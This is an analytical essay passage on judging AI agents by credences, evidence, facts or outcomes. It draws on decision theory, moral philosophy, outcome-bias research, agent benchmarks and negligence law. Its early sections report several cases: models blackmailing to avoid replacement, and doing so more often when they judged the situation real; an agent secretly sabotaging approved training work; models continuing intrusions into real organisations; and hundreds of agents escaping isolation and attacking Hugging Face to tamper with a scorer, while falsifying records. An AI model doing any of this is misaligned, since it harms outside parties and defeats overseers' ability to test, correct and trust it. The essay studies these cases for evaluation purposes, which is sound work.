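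If the model cared only about harm to real people, we would expect it to blackmail more often when it said it was in a test, since a test has nobody to hurt. It may have blackmailed less often in those runs to look good to its evaluators, or because blackmail had no point when nobody was really going to replace it. These explanations involve different utilities, and the two percentages fit both. The stated belief may also have had no influence on the choice. Anthropic left the model to decide in each run whether the situation was real, so whatever inclined it towards blackmail could also have inclined it to call the situation real. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its actions, and says it can't be sure of any of these conclusions.

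If we take the model's statements at face value, only the agent's own credences distinguish the runs. Nobody was hurt in any of them, and Anthropic knew that the company was fictional, so all 80 or so blackmail emails were harmless judged by either the facts or the designer's credences. Judged by the agent's own credences, 59 of them were attempts to coerce a real person. A developer deciding whether to deploy the model should care most about those 59, because they are evidence of what it would do when it believes its situation is real. Anthropic suspects that models normally believe this. Its models also blackmailed at high rates when they weren't told to consider whether the situation was real, and in this experiment it saw similar rates only when the model had decided that it was.

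Later results are mixed. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran newer models through a scenario in which an AI research agent objects to a training experiment that its team has approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It said at some point that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of the 20, and it sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. These runs don't show the large gap found in the 2025 study, but 20 runs are too few to rule one out, and both the model and the task were different. Lynch and colleagues also point out that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

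They also note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Lower blackmail rates on those tests don't by themselves show whether a model has lost its tendency to blackmail people or has learned to recognize the test.

### When the test reached real organisations

In 2026 some agents made the opposite mistake and took real systems for part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a supposedly simulated network. The prompt told the model that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it, and neither company knew. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model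 had entered the real systems of outside organisations, affecting three organisations in total.

The three models involved responded differently as the evidence grew:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, took a real company for its intended target. In all four it eventually recognized that the systems were real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if it were on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. It never reconsidered.
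- An unreleased research model assumed for most of its run that its targets were simulated. It then found evidence that one was real, concluded that it was, and stopped.

Anthropic's own credences would not have caught the problem at the time. While the tests were running, Anthropic believed that nothing outside the simulation was within reach, and on that assumption there was nothing wrong with attacking whatever the models found. The models held the same belief because of Anthropic's prompt. Judged by the facts, all six runs were intrusions into organisations that had not agreed to take part. Anthropic's credences support that verdict only from late July, when it found the mistake.

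Judging each agent by its own credences gives different verdicts on the runs. The research model comes out best because it acted on a false belief and stopped once it corrected that belief. Opus 4.7 is harder to judge. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, so it may have believed it had permission. In its overall analysis, Anthropic gives this reason for every case in which a model knew a system was real and kept going, but its account of the individual runs includes this reasoning for only two of these four. If the model had no such belief in the other two, it knowingly attacked a company that hadn't consented.

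Mythos 5 might seem to be excused, because it believed it was in a simulation. But that depends on how sure it was. Suppose that completing the exercise is worth +10, and that breaking into a real organisation costs 1,000. If r is the agent's credence that the systems are real, carrying on is worth 10 − 1,000r, which is positive only when r is below 0.01. With those payoffs, an agent that was 98 per cent sure it was in a simulation should still have stopped. Anthropic's account gives no probability for any of the models. It does say that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed, which is a judgment on something other than the model's credences. It also says that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. (Whether the model should have been so sure, given the evidence in front of it, is a question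 about what that evidence supported.)

OpenAI's agents had a different false belief. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a week in July when OpenAI was testing agents on security tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, worked on it with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, these agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They did not think that Hugging Face was part of a simulation.

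The agents were mistaken about how OpenAI would score them. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. In the short summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

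Given the agents' own credences, the attack had a purpose, because it might have told them how to get a passing score. In fact it had none, because the scorer they hoped to trick did not exist. But their false belief doesn't excuse them, because it wasn't about whether the victim was real or whether they had permission. OpenAI was also mistaken about whether the agents were isolated, although it had some warning. Only days earlier, it had paused several evaluations while it dealt with a previous breach by its agents.

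This case also shows that testing an agent's motives by correcting its beliefs can mislead. If OpenAI had told the agents that nobody would check how they got their answers, most of them would have lost their main stated reason for attacking Hugging Face and would probably have submitted the answers and stopped. An evaluator who saw only this might conclude that the attack had been an honest mistake, even though the agents had been willing all along to cheat, and to harm an outside company if cheating seemed to require it.

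The evidence about what these agents believed is also weaker than it would be for a single run. METR had about 1,300 long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so it relied heavily on AI agents to read them. It found that these readers often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that the agents under study had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

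## Judging by the facts: outcomes and true probabilities

An evaluator who wants to go by the facts can judge the patch agent by the realized outcome (what happened) or by the true fault rate. These standards led to opposite verdicts on the patch, though people tend to treat them as one because neither depends on anyone's beliefs.

An evaluator can learn the realized outcome by waiting, but a true probability is harder to define. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, describes it as a feature of the world that doesn't vary from person to person, and gives the example of a coin with the same face on both sides. If someone tosses the coin forever, the proportion of heads will be either 1 or 0, depending on which face it has, whatever anyone believes.

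A patch is harder to judge this way, because its true fault rate depends on how we describe it. One in twenty patches of this kind is faulty, but every patch with exactly this code is faulty, because they all contain the same bug. With a detailed enough description, the true probability of a fault becomes 0 or 1, and judging by it is the same as judging by the outcome. An evaluator who wants to keep the two standards distinct has to decide which details to leave out. The obvious choice is to leave out whatever the agent couldn't have seen, but that makes the standard depend on the agent's evidence as well as on the facts.

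Either standard can expose mistakes that an agent cannot detect from its own credences. Kim builds on a 1982 theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid about forecasters, such as a machine that predicts rain. Given its own probabilities, the machine is certain that it will be well calibrated in the long run, meaning that it will rain on 30 per cent of the days for which it forecasts a 30 per cent chance, but it can be wrong about this. The dogmatic server agent was almost certain that waiting would be a disaster, but anyone who knew the true value of waiting could see that the agent was giving up 0.4 on every patch.

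### Regret

That 0.4 is an example of regret, which is the best achievable value minus the value the agent obtained. Suppose that the logs contain no useful warnings, so the agent can only install every patch or wait every time. If the true fault rate is θ, installing is worth 10 − 100θ per patch on average and waiting is worth 0. The best achievable value is the larger of the two, so

regret of always installing = max(0, 10 − 100θ) − (10 − 100θ)

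regret of always waiting = max(0, 10 − 100θ).

At the true rate of 0.05, installing has no regret and waiting has a regret of 5 per patch. This is regret in a fixed environment. Someone who doesn't know the true rate can't calculate this regret, but can still compare the two policies across several possible environments. Worst-case regret is the largest regret a policy has in any of them. Prior-averaged regret is the mean across them, weighted by somebody's prior. The table uses two possible fault rates, 0.05 and 0.25, with a prior of 0.9 on the lower one.

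| Policy | Regret at a rate of 0.05 | Regret at a rate of 0.25 | Worst-case regret | Prior-averaged regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always install | 0 | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Always wait | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |

Waiting has lower worst-case regret and installing has lower average regret, so a claim that an agent has "low regret" means little unless we know which kind. Only regret in a fixed environment depends on the facts alone. Worst-case regret needs no probabilities, but somebody has to decide which fault rates to include, and adding a rate of 1 would raise the worst-case regret of installing from 15 to 90. A designer who reports prior-averaged regret is still judging the agent by somebody's credences, because this measure ranks policies exactly as expected utility under the same prior does. The rankings match because the best achievable value averages 4.5 whichever policy the agent follows.

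"Best achievable" can also mean best with hindsight. If five patches in a hundred are faulty, an agent that installs them all earns 500, while someone who knew which five to avoid would earn 950. The agent's regret by this measure is 450, even though no policy available to it would have done better on average, because the logs contained no useful warnings.

### Objectivism and the drug case

Philosophers have a similar dispute about right and wrong. Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, distinguishes three views. Subjectivists hold that whether an act is wrong depends on the agent's beliefs or evidence. Objectivists hold that it depends on all the other facts, and ecumenists hold that it depends on both. If we care only about results, objectivism implies that the right act is the one that would in fact have the best results.

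Frank Jackson published the best-known objection in 1991. A doctor is treating a patient for a skin complaint and has three drugs. One will certainly bring partial relief. Of the other two, one will cure the patient completely and one will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If a complete cure is worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −1,000, guessing between the two uncertain drugs has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495, so the doctor should clearly give the safe drug.

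The doctor knows that the safe drug is not the best one, just as we know that blocking neither shaft is not best for the miners. A conscientious doctor would still give the safe drug. But if the right act is the one that would in fact turn out best, that doctor would be knowingly doing wrong. Jackson concluded that what we ought to do depends on probabilities, not simply on which act would turn out best.

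Objectivists can reply by pointing to advice. Suppose the doctor asks a colleague which drug to give, and the colleague knows which one cures. The colleague will name that drug. It would be strange to reply that the doctor ought to give the safe drug because the doctor doesn't know which one cures, but that this will change once the colleague says which it is. The doctor seems to have been asking about the facts from the start.

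Graham answered Jackson in a 2010 article, "In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation". He argued that conscientious people care about how serious a wrong is, as well as whether an act is wrong. Giving the safe drug is a minor wrong because the patient misses a complete cure, while giving the lethal drug is a terrible one. A conscientious doctor will therefore knowingly commit the minor wrong to avoid a high risk of the terrible one.

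This removes the contradiction, because an objectivist can say that the doctor acts wrongly and also acts as a good person would. But the doctor has to weigh the possible wrongs by their probabilities. If we measure the seriousness of a wrong by how far the act falls short of the best one, the safe drug falls short by 2, and a guess falls short by either 0 or 1,010, an average of 505. These are regrets averaged over a prior, and minimizing them is the same as maximizing expected utility. Objectivism determines which act was wrong, but the doctor's decision still rests on a probability of one half, and objectivism doesn't settle whose probability that should be.

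Calling a choice "wrong" whenever another would have turned out better is also a poor basis for correcting anyone. The safe drug is never the best of the three, while a guess between the other two picks the best drug half the time. A developer who scored a medical agent by how often it chose the best drug would therefore give it 0 per cent for choosing the safe drug and 50 per cent for guessing. Averaging the values of the outcomes avoids this, since the safe drug then scores 8 and guessing scores −495. Outcome-based evaluation can therefore rank these choices correctly, as long as it counts how bad the failures are and covers enough cases for some of them to occur.

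### How outcomes distort people's judgments

People find it hard to separate a decision from its result when they judge a single case, even when they want to. A bad result can be a legitimate clue if we know nothing else about the decision, because it may mean that the decision maker ignored some warning. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ruled out that inference by giving their subjects all the relevant information the decision maker had, so any remaining effect of the outcome on their judgments was outcome bias.

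In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Baron and Hershey reminded them to rate the quality of the thinking. In one case, a man of 55 with a heart condition could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

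Subjects reading a medical story might suspect that the physician knew more than the story mentioned, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man chose between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome affected ratings even when he declined it. When he took the certain $200, subjects rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

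Baron and Hershey asked eight students from the first experiment whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no but still showed the bias. The bias appeared again in a later experiment that used only the decision ratings of subjects who said outcomes were irrelevant to a decision's quality.

The sample of twenty students was small, and each student saw both versions of each case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was large, and Aiyer and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, but they tested only one scenario. Neither study included a group that didn't learn the outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from praise for success and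 how much from blame for failure.

Unlike in the original, most respondents in the replication thought that outcomes *should* count, with an average answer above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. For them, the gap in ratings may reflect a standard they accept rather than a lapse. But the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count also gave higher ratings after a success, 1.71 against 0.96.

All these decision makers were human, and the size of the effect depended on who they were. In the replication, a failure lowered ratings of a physician's decision by 1.36 points and ratings of a patient's own decision by 0.86. People might judge a software agent as harshly as a physician, or more harshly, but these experiments didn't test that.

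### Language models and bad luck

Developers increasingly use language models to evaluate agents, and some agents review their own past runs and store the lessons for later. If a model mistakes bad luck for a bad decision, that error could end up in an agent's evaluation or in the lessons it stores.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 models and 256 invented tasks. Each task had two tools, one that had worked in 80 to 93 per cent of past runs and another that had worked in 50 to 70 per cent. In the most important scripted run, an agent chose the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson, the full record of both tools and news of the failure, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when an irrelevant note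 replaced the lesson.

Not all of that increase is a clear mistake. Half the records included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and in those tasks the effect was about 4 percentage points. It was about 18 points in the other tasks, where a recent failure could have been a sign that the tool had broken. The models also differed greatly. Qwen 3.8 Max switched to the worse tool after such a failure 39.1 per cent of the time, while three models never did. One of the three, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect on the models as a group.

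The instructions for writing the lesson also affected the rate. After a failure, the standard instruction is to write recovery procedures, which suggests that something needs to change. When Nakayashiki added a note to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the rate fell to 7.5 per cent. It fell to 3.1 per cent with a single instruction for both successes and failures that allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change.

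These models were choosing tools, not grading anyone, so the experiment tests the consequences of outcome bias more than the ratings themselves. On ratings, Nakayashiki cites Almeida and colleagues (2024), who repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. Hindsight bias is a slightly different error, in which a judge who knows the outcome overestimates how likely it was. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists another problem, "fallacy oversight", in which a model acting as judge may overlook faulty reasoning and check only whether the final result is correct.

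Some judges never see the agent's reasoning. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model that saw only an agent's final reply had to detect faults in how the agent had worked. On four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 20 to 26 per cent of the faulty runs in one test. It also flagged 23 of 100 runs with no fault, so it did little better than guessing. The judge needed to see the agent's steps to detect any of these four kinds.

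### When outcomes are good evidence

Outcomes are much more informative when there are many of them. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where each draw provides some evidence about the proportion of red cards. Similarly, a long record of installations gives the company evidence about the fault rate under the agent's policy.

Suppose the company wants to show that the rate is below 0.1, the break-even point for installing. If the rate were 0.1 and the runs were independent, the chance of n runs in a row without a fault would be 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.052 for 28 runs and 0.047 for 29. So after 29 runs without a fault, the company can exclude a fault rate of 0.1 or more at 95 per cent confidence. For a rate r, the number of runs needed is

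n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r), or roughly 3/r when r is small.

To exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 runs without a fault.

Passing such a test is good evidence, but failing it may not be. At the true rate of 0.05, installing is worthwhile, yet the chance of 29 runs without a fault is only 0.95²⁹, or about 23 per cent, so a good agent would fail more than three times out of four. If the company allowed one fault, it would need 46 runs to draw the same conclusion.

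A 95 per cent confidence level also does not mean that the company should be 95 per cent sure. Suppose two auditors each think that the fault rate is either 0.05 or 0.12. The first starts with equal credence in each, and 29 runs without a fault raise that auditor's credence in the lower rate to about 0.9. The second starts with a credence of only 0.1 in the lower rate, and the same runs raise it to just over 0.5. They would need far more runs before their priors stopped mattering.

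Many reports on agents don't mention this uncertainty. *FlyAOC* (2026) notes that the papers introducing several influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench for software work and WebArena for tasks on websites, gave success rates without confidence intervals.

Rare disasters are the hardest case, because the worse the possible loss, the lower the fault rate the company can accept. If a faulty patch cost 9,990 instead of 90, the break-even point would fall to 0.001, and the company would need about 3,000 test runs. If the rate really were 0.001, that many runs would have a 95 per cent chance of causing the disaster at least once. The company could test in a simulation, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulation is and, as the blackmail experiments suggested, on whether the agent behaves the same way when it suspects a test.

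Some choices happen only once. A company that moves all its records to a new system can't repeat the move to see how often it fails. It can look at similar moves by other companies, but somebody has to decide which ones are similar enough to count. Even a long track record may contain fewer independent trials than it seems to. If the agent installs one patch on 29 identical servers, the company has tested only one patch, so the calculation above doesn't apply.

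Conditions can also change. Kim proves, under some basic assumptions, that a machine can learn true probabilities only if it can observe them directly, which roughly means working them out from frequencies in the true population. The events don't have to be independent, but they must keep following the same distribution. If the supplier changes how it builds its patches, or an attacker starts tampering with them, a perfect record on last year's patches may be of little use in predicting how this year's will perform.

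### Benchmarks that score the decision

Most agent benchmarks record whether the agent completed the task. A few recent ones also assess how well it could have done with the information it had.

The simplest way to do this is to compare an agent's results with those of other strategies under the same conditions. *Business Arena* (2026) has agents run businesses in a simulated marketplace and ranks them by final net worth. To interpret the rankings, it compares the agents with fixed strategies that use only information available to the agents. A low net worth is weaker evidence against an agent if every such strategy also did badly in that market.

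In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), an agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion or a supplier's health, affect these costs, and the agent has to infer them from unreliable weekly reports. Some reports are ambiguous even to a perfect reasoner. For example, a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure.

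Deb and Krishnan compare the agent with two other policies on the same sequence of events. One orders up to a fixed stock level every week and ignores the warning signs. The other receives the same reports as the agent, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes whichever of a small set of actions costs least on average. An agent scores 0 if its total cost matches the first policy's and 1 if it matches the second's. Since all three face the same shocks, a hard year alone doesn't lower the agent's score.

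They ran Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 on fifty such sequences. All four identified between 84 and 88 per cent of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two did worse than the policy that ignored every warning. Those two ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had correctly diagnosed a problem, but they seem to have spent more on protection than it was worth. From the final cost alone, a reader could tell that they did badly, but not that they had identified the problems and then overreacted.

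Judging the agents with hindsight would have been harsher. Deb and Krishnan note that another benchmark, AIM-Bench, compares agents' orders with the best orders for the demand that actually occurred, and that a third, RetailBench, gives its reference policy facts that the agent never sees. Both methods penalize an agent for not knowing what it could not have known, as the regret of 450 does in the patch example.

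*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) scores individual decisions instead of whole runs. Three small language models played five games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker, where bad decisions still win some hands. At each decision, the researchers asked the model for its belief about the opponent's hidden state, such as the card it held. They compared this belief with the correct posterior for an opponent playing a near-perfect strategy, and the model's action with the best response to its stated belief. The models chose a best response between 39 and 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 36 to 38 per cent by chance. Larger models may well do better, but a win rate would not have revealed this problem.

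These methods require detailed knowledge of the world. The correct posterior in the poker games is exact against only one of the four opponents, because the others don't play the strategy it assumes. The reference policy in *STOCKTAKE* uses the true probability of every change in the hidden conditions, while the agents get only a description in words, so part of an agent's shortfall may come from lacking those figures. Deb and Krishnan could supply the probabilities because they had built the simulation. A company scoring its patch agent this way would have to use its own estimate of the fault rate, and the score would depend on that estimate.

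## Judging by what the evidence supported

The patch agent had access to logs that supported a credence of 0.12 that the patch was faulty. By the evidence-relative standard, it should have waited for the human check, even though it believed the risk was only 0.02 and the true fault rate was 0.05. It could have met this standard without knowing the facts by drawing the right conclusion from the evidence it had.

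Derek Parfit distinguished this standard from its neighbours in *On What Matters* (2011). According to his definitions, as The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* gives them, an act is wrong in

- the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts;
- the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true;
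- the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

Parfit wanted to keep all three, because people who use only some of them may disagree needlessly.

His definitions need some care in a case like the patch, because the evidence has to determine how likely a fault is, not just whether to believe there is one. The logs didn't give anyone a decisive reason to believe that the patch was faulty. But if the agent had rounded a 12 per cent chance of a fault down to "the patch is sound", it would have installed it.

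Michael Zimmerman, who defended the evidence-relative view in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), builds in the probabilities. On his account, we ought to choose the act with the best prospects, which roughly means the highest expected value, using the probabilities that our evidence supports. He relies on the drug case. A conscientious doctor gives the safe drug, and Zimmerman argues that conscientious people don't knowingly do what is wrong overall, so giving the safe drug can't be wrong. (Graham's reply was that they do, when the wrong is a minor one.)

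The drug case doesn't show that evidence matters more than belief, because the doctor's beliefs match her evidence. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that if obligations depended on beliefs, people could escape their obligations by failing to believe an inconvenient truth, however strong the evidence for it. A developer could likewise free an agent from its obligations by training it to disregard warnings.

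### The miners at different odds

In the miners case, let q be the probability that the ten miners are in shaft A. The expected numbers saved are

block A: 10q

block B: 10(1 − q)

block neither: 9.

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking A is better only when q, the probability that the miners are in A, is above 0.9, and blocking B only when q is below 0.1. Blocking neither is best for any probability between those values, so the rescuer doesn't need precise odds. The philosopher Michael Shaffer makes the two shafts equally likely, but in the wording of the philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, which *The miners paradox* reproduces, we simply don't know where the miners are.

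Suppose the rescuer hears tapping from shaft A, which raises the probability that the miners are in A to 0.95 on her evidence. Blocking A would save 9.5 miners on average, so by the evidence she should block it. If she dismisses the tapping and keeps a credence of 0.5, blocking neither shaft is right by her own credences but wrong by her evidence. If the tapping was an echo and the miners are in B, blocking A kills all ten, even though her evidence supported blocking it.

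The case also creates a logical puzzle, which Kolodny and MacFarlane set out in "Ifs and Oughts" (2010). If the miners are in A, we ought to block A. If they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts, yet we ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that we can't always infer "we ought to do X" from "if P, we ought to do X" and P. In their view, the "if" adds P to the information we are using, so the conditional describes what we ought to do given information we don't have.

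People writing rules for an agent can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the company can test a patch before deciding, which reduces the value of the outcome by 1. Testing is never the best act given the facts, because the agent ought to install a sound patch at once and reject a faulty one at once. But at a fault probability of 0.12, a reliable test followed by the right decision has an expected value of 0.88 × 10 − 1 = +7.8, compared with −2 for installing without a test and 0 for rejecting.

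### What a better-informed adviser should say

In *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026), a rescuer concludes that she ought to block neither shaft. An adviser then tells her, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If the adviser knows where the miners are, this is clearly good advice. But if what she ought to do depends on her evidence, which favours neither shaft, the advice seems false.

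Kiesewetter calls this the problem of advice. One response is that the adviser is using "ought" in another sense, relative to the adviser's own evidence. But then the adviser and the rescuer don't disagree, and it would make no sense for the rescuer to reply, "You're right, I was wrong." As an alternative to tying "ought" to the agent's evidence, Kolodny and MacFarlane propose that the relevant information can be that of whoever is assessing the claim. Kiesewetter objects that such theories allow several incompatible answers to be true of the same agent at once, and the agent can act on only one.

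His own solution is that what someone ought to do at a given time depends on the evidence available to them at that time, not on the evidence available when somebody makes the judgment. The adviser can truly say that the rescuer ought to block shaft A, because she will have the adviser's information by the time she acts. On this view, she was wrong earlier to think she ought to block neither shaft.

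Kolodny and MacFarlane have a good objection to this. Even if the rescuer can't hear the adviser, or doesn't trust the adviser, it seems natural for the adviser to think that the rescuer ought to block A. Kiesewetter answers that if she can't hear the advice, or has good reason to distrust the adviser, she ought to block neither, because anything else would be too risky. If she hears the advice and her distrust is unjustified, she ought to block A, because she has the evidence and is failing to use it.

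The hardest case for Kiesewetter is a bystander who knows where the miners are and refuses to tell the rescuer. On his view, the bystander can truthfully say, "You ought to block neither." Kiesewetter accepts this but says the remark is misleading, because people normally take such statements to reflect the best information the speaker could give them. This is a little uncomfortable, but the obvious complaint is about the bystander's silence, and that doesn't give the rescuer a reason to gamble with ten lives.

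The timing rule is useful to an evaluator whether or not the theory about "ought" is correct. A supplier's warning counts if it reaches the patch agent a minute before installation, even if the agent has already decided what to do, but not if it arrives a minute after installation. An evaluator can also use all three of Parfit's senses in one review, because Kiesewetter's demand for a single answer applies only to the agent, which has to either install the patch or not.

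### What counts as an AI agent's evidence?

Kiesewetter describes a person's evidence, roughly, as the facts she would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly. With a software agent, it is harder to say which facts those are. Suppose the patch agent received a short summary of the logs, which supported a fault probability of 0.05. The full logs, which it could have opened, supported 0.12. An hour earlier, the supplier had posted a notice on its website that would have raised the figure to 0.6. The agent should install the patch if only the summary counts as evidence, and wait if the full logs or the notice count too.

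The summary is the easiest to check, because the company can see what text the agent received. But if only the summary counts, an agent that never opened anything would have very little evidence and be very hard to fault. Counting everything it could have looked up is too demanding, since an agent with internet access could look up almost anything.

A better approach is to judge the decision not to look as a separate choice. On the summary alone, installing has an expected value of +5. An agent that could find out for certain whether the patch was faulty would install it only if it was sound, for an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. So even on the summary, finding out was worth up to 4.5. If reading the logs and the supplier's notice would have taken almost no effort, the agent's mistake was failing to read them, and we can say so without pretending it already knew what they contained. Russell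 and Norvig's man who crossed the busy road without looking made the same mistake.

Sensors are different because the agent usually can't choose them. A car without a rear camera has no evidence about what is behind it, and it may be doing the best it can when it reverses. The designer left the camera out, based on their own evidence about what happens when cars reverse.

An agent is also limited in what it can work out from its evidence. If it has the patch's code, in one sense it has conclusive evidence of the bug, because a perfect reasoner could find the bug by reading the code. But if we count everything that follows from the evidence, the standard becomes the same as judging by the facts. An evaluator has to allow for the time and computing power the agent had. A few seconds may be enough to notice a warning in the logs but not to analyse a million lines of code.

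Even when everyone agrees on the evidence, it may not support a single probability. Suppose the logs record 25 similar patches, of which three, or 12 per cent, were faulty. An auditor who starts by treating every fault rate as equally likely would put the probability that the next patch is faulty at (3 + 1)/(25 + 2), or about 0.15. Another auditor, whose prior is as strong as a record of five faults in 100 patches, would put it at (3 + 5)/(25 + 100), or about 0.06. The first would wait and the second would install. If the second auditor's prior comes from data on other suppliers, the first may change their mind after seeing that data, but they still have to agree on how similar those suppliers are. Some philosophers think a given body of evidence always supports exactly one reasonable credence. Savage didn't, and if he was right, the evidence sometimes won't settle whether the agent chose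 well.

But the evidence often does settle which probability was reasonable. The 2026 date that Mythos 5 took as a sign of staging was not evidence of a simulation, because a real system would have had that date too.

### What courts and legislators require

Nobody can sue a software agent, so courts look at the conduct of the people and companies behind it. In negligence cases, they ask whether someone took the care a reasonable person would have taken. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), English judges refused to use the defendant's own beliefs as the standard. The defendant had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he should be liable only if he had failed to act honestly to the best of his own judgment, but the court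 held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence.

The law doesn't expect a reasonable person to know what nobody knew at the time. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two patients who were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. Doctors didn't know of that danger in 1947. Lord Justice Denning said that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the Court of Appeal found no negligence.

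The American judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard. An owner is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. For the patch, the precaution is waiting. Its burden is the expected gain the company gives up, 10(1 − p), and the expected loss it avoids is 90p. Installing is negligent at a fault probability of 0.12, where the burden is 8.8 and the avoided loss is 10.8, but not at 0.05, where they are 9.5 and 4.5. The break-even probability is 0.1, as before.

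Hand's formula therefore can't be applied without a value for P, the probability of harm. Hand relied on facts the barge's owner could have known, such as the short January days and the wartime rush in New York Harbor. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, refers to the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm. Courts don't have to use the formula, and judges usually instruct juries on reasonable care instead.

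Britain has chosen to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorize. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The second aim is about outcomes, so a fleet could in principle drive carefully and still fail to achieve it.

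These rules are not yet complete. The Department for Transport opened a consultation on the draft principles on 17 June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September as the closing date and ten as the number of principles. The government based them on several kinds of careful driving, and *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists "hazard anticipation, perception and reaction" among these. A car that responds perfectly to every hazard it has identified could therefore still fall short if a careful driver would have anticipated a hazard that the car did not.

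Under European product law, a much larger body of evidence counts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers software, doesn't require injured people to prove that a manufacturer was negligent, only that a defect in its product caused the damage. But the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The relevant period includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which may be years if the manufacturer keeps updating the software. Member states can restrict this defence. They have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it will apply only to products that reach the market after that date. As of October 2026, courts still apply the 1985 directive, which has a similar defence.

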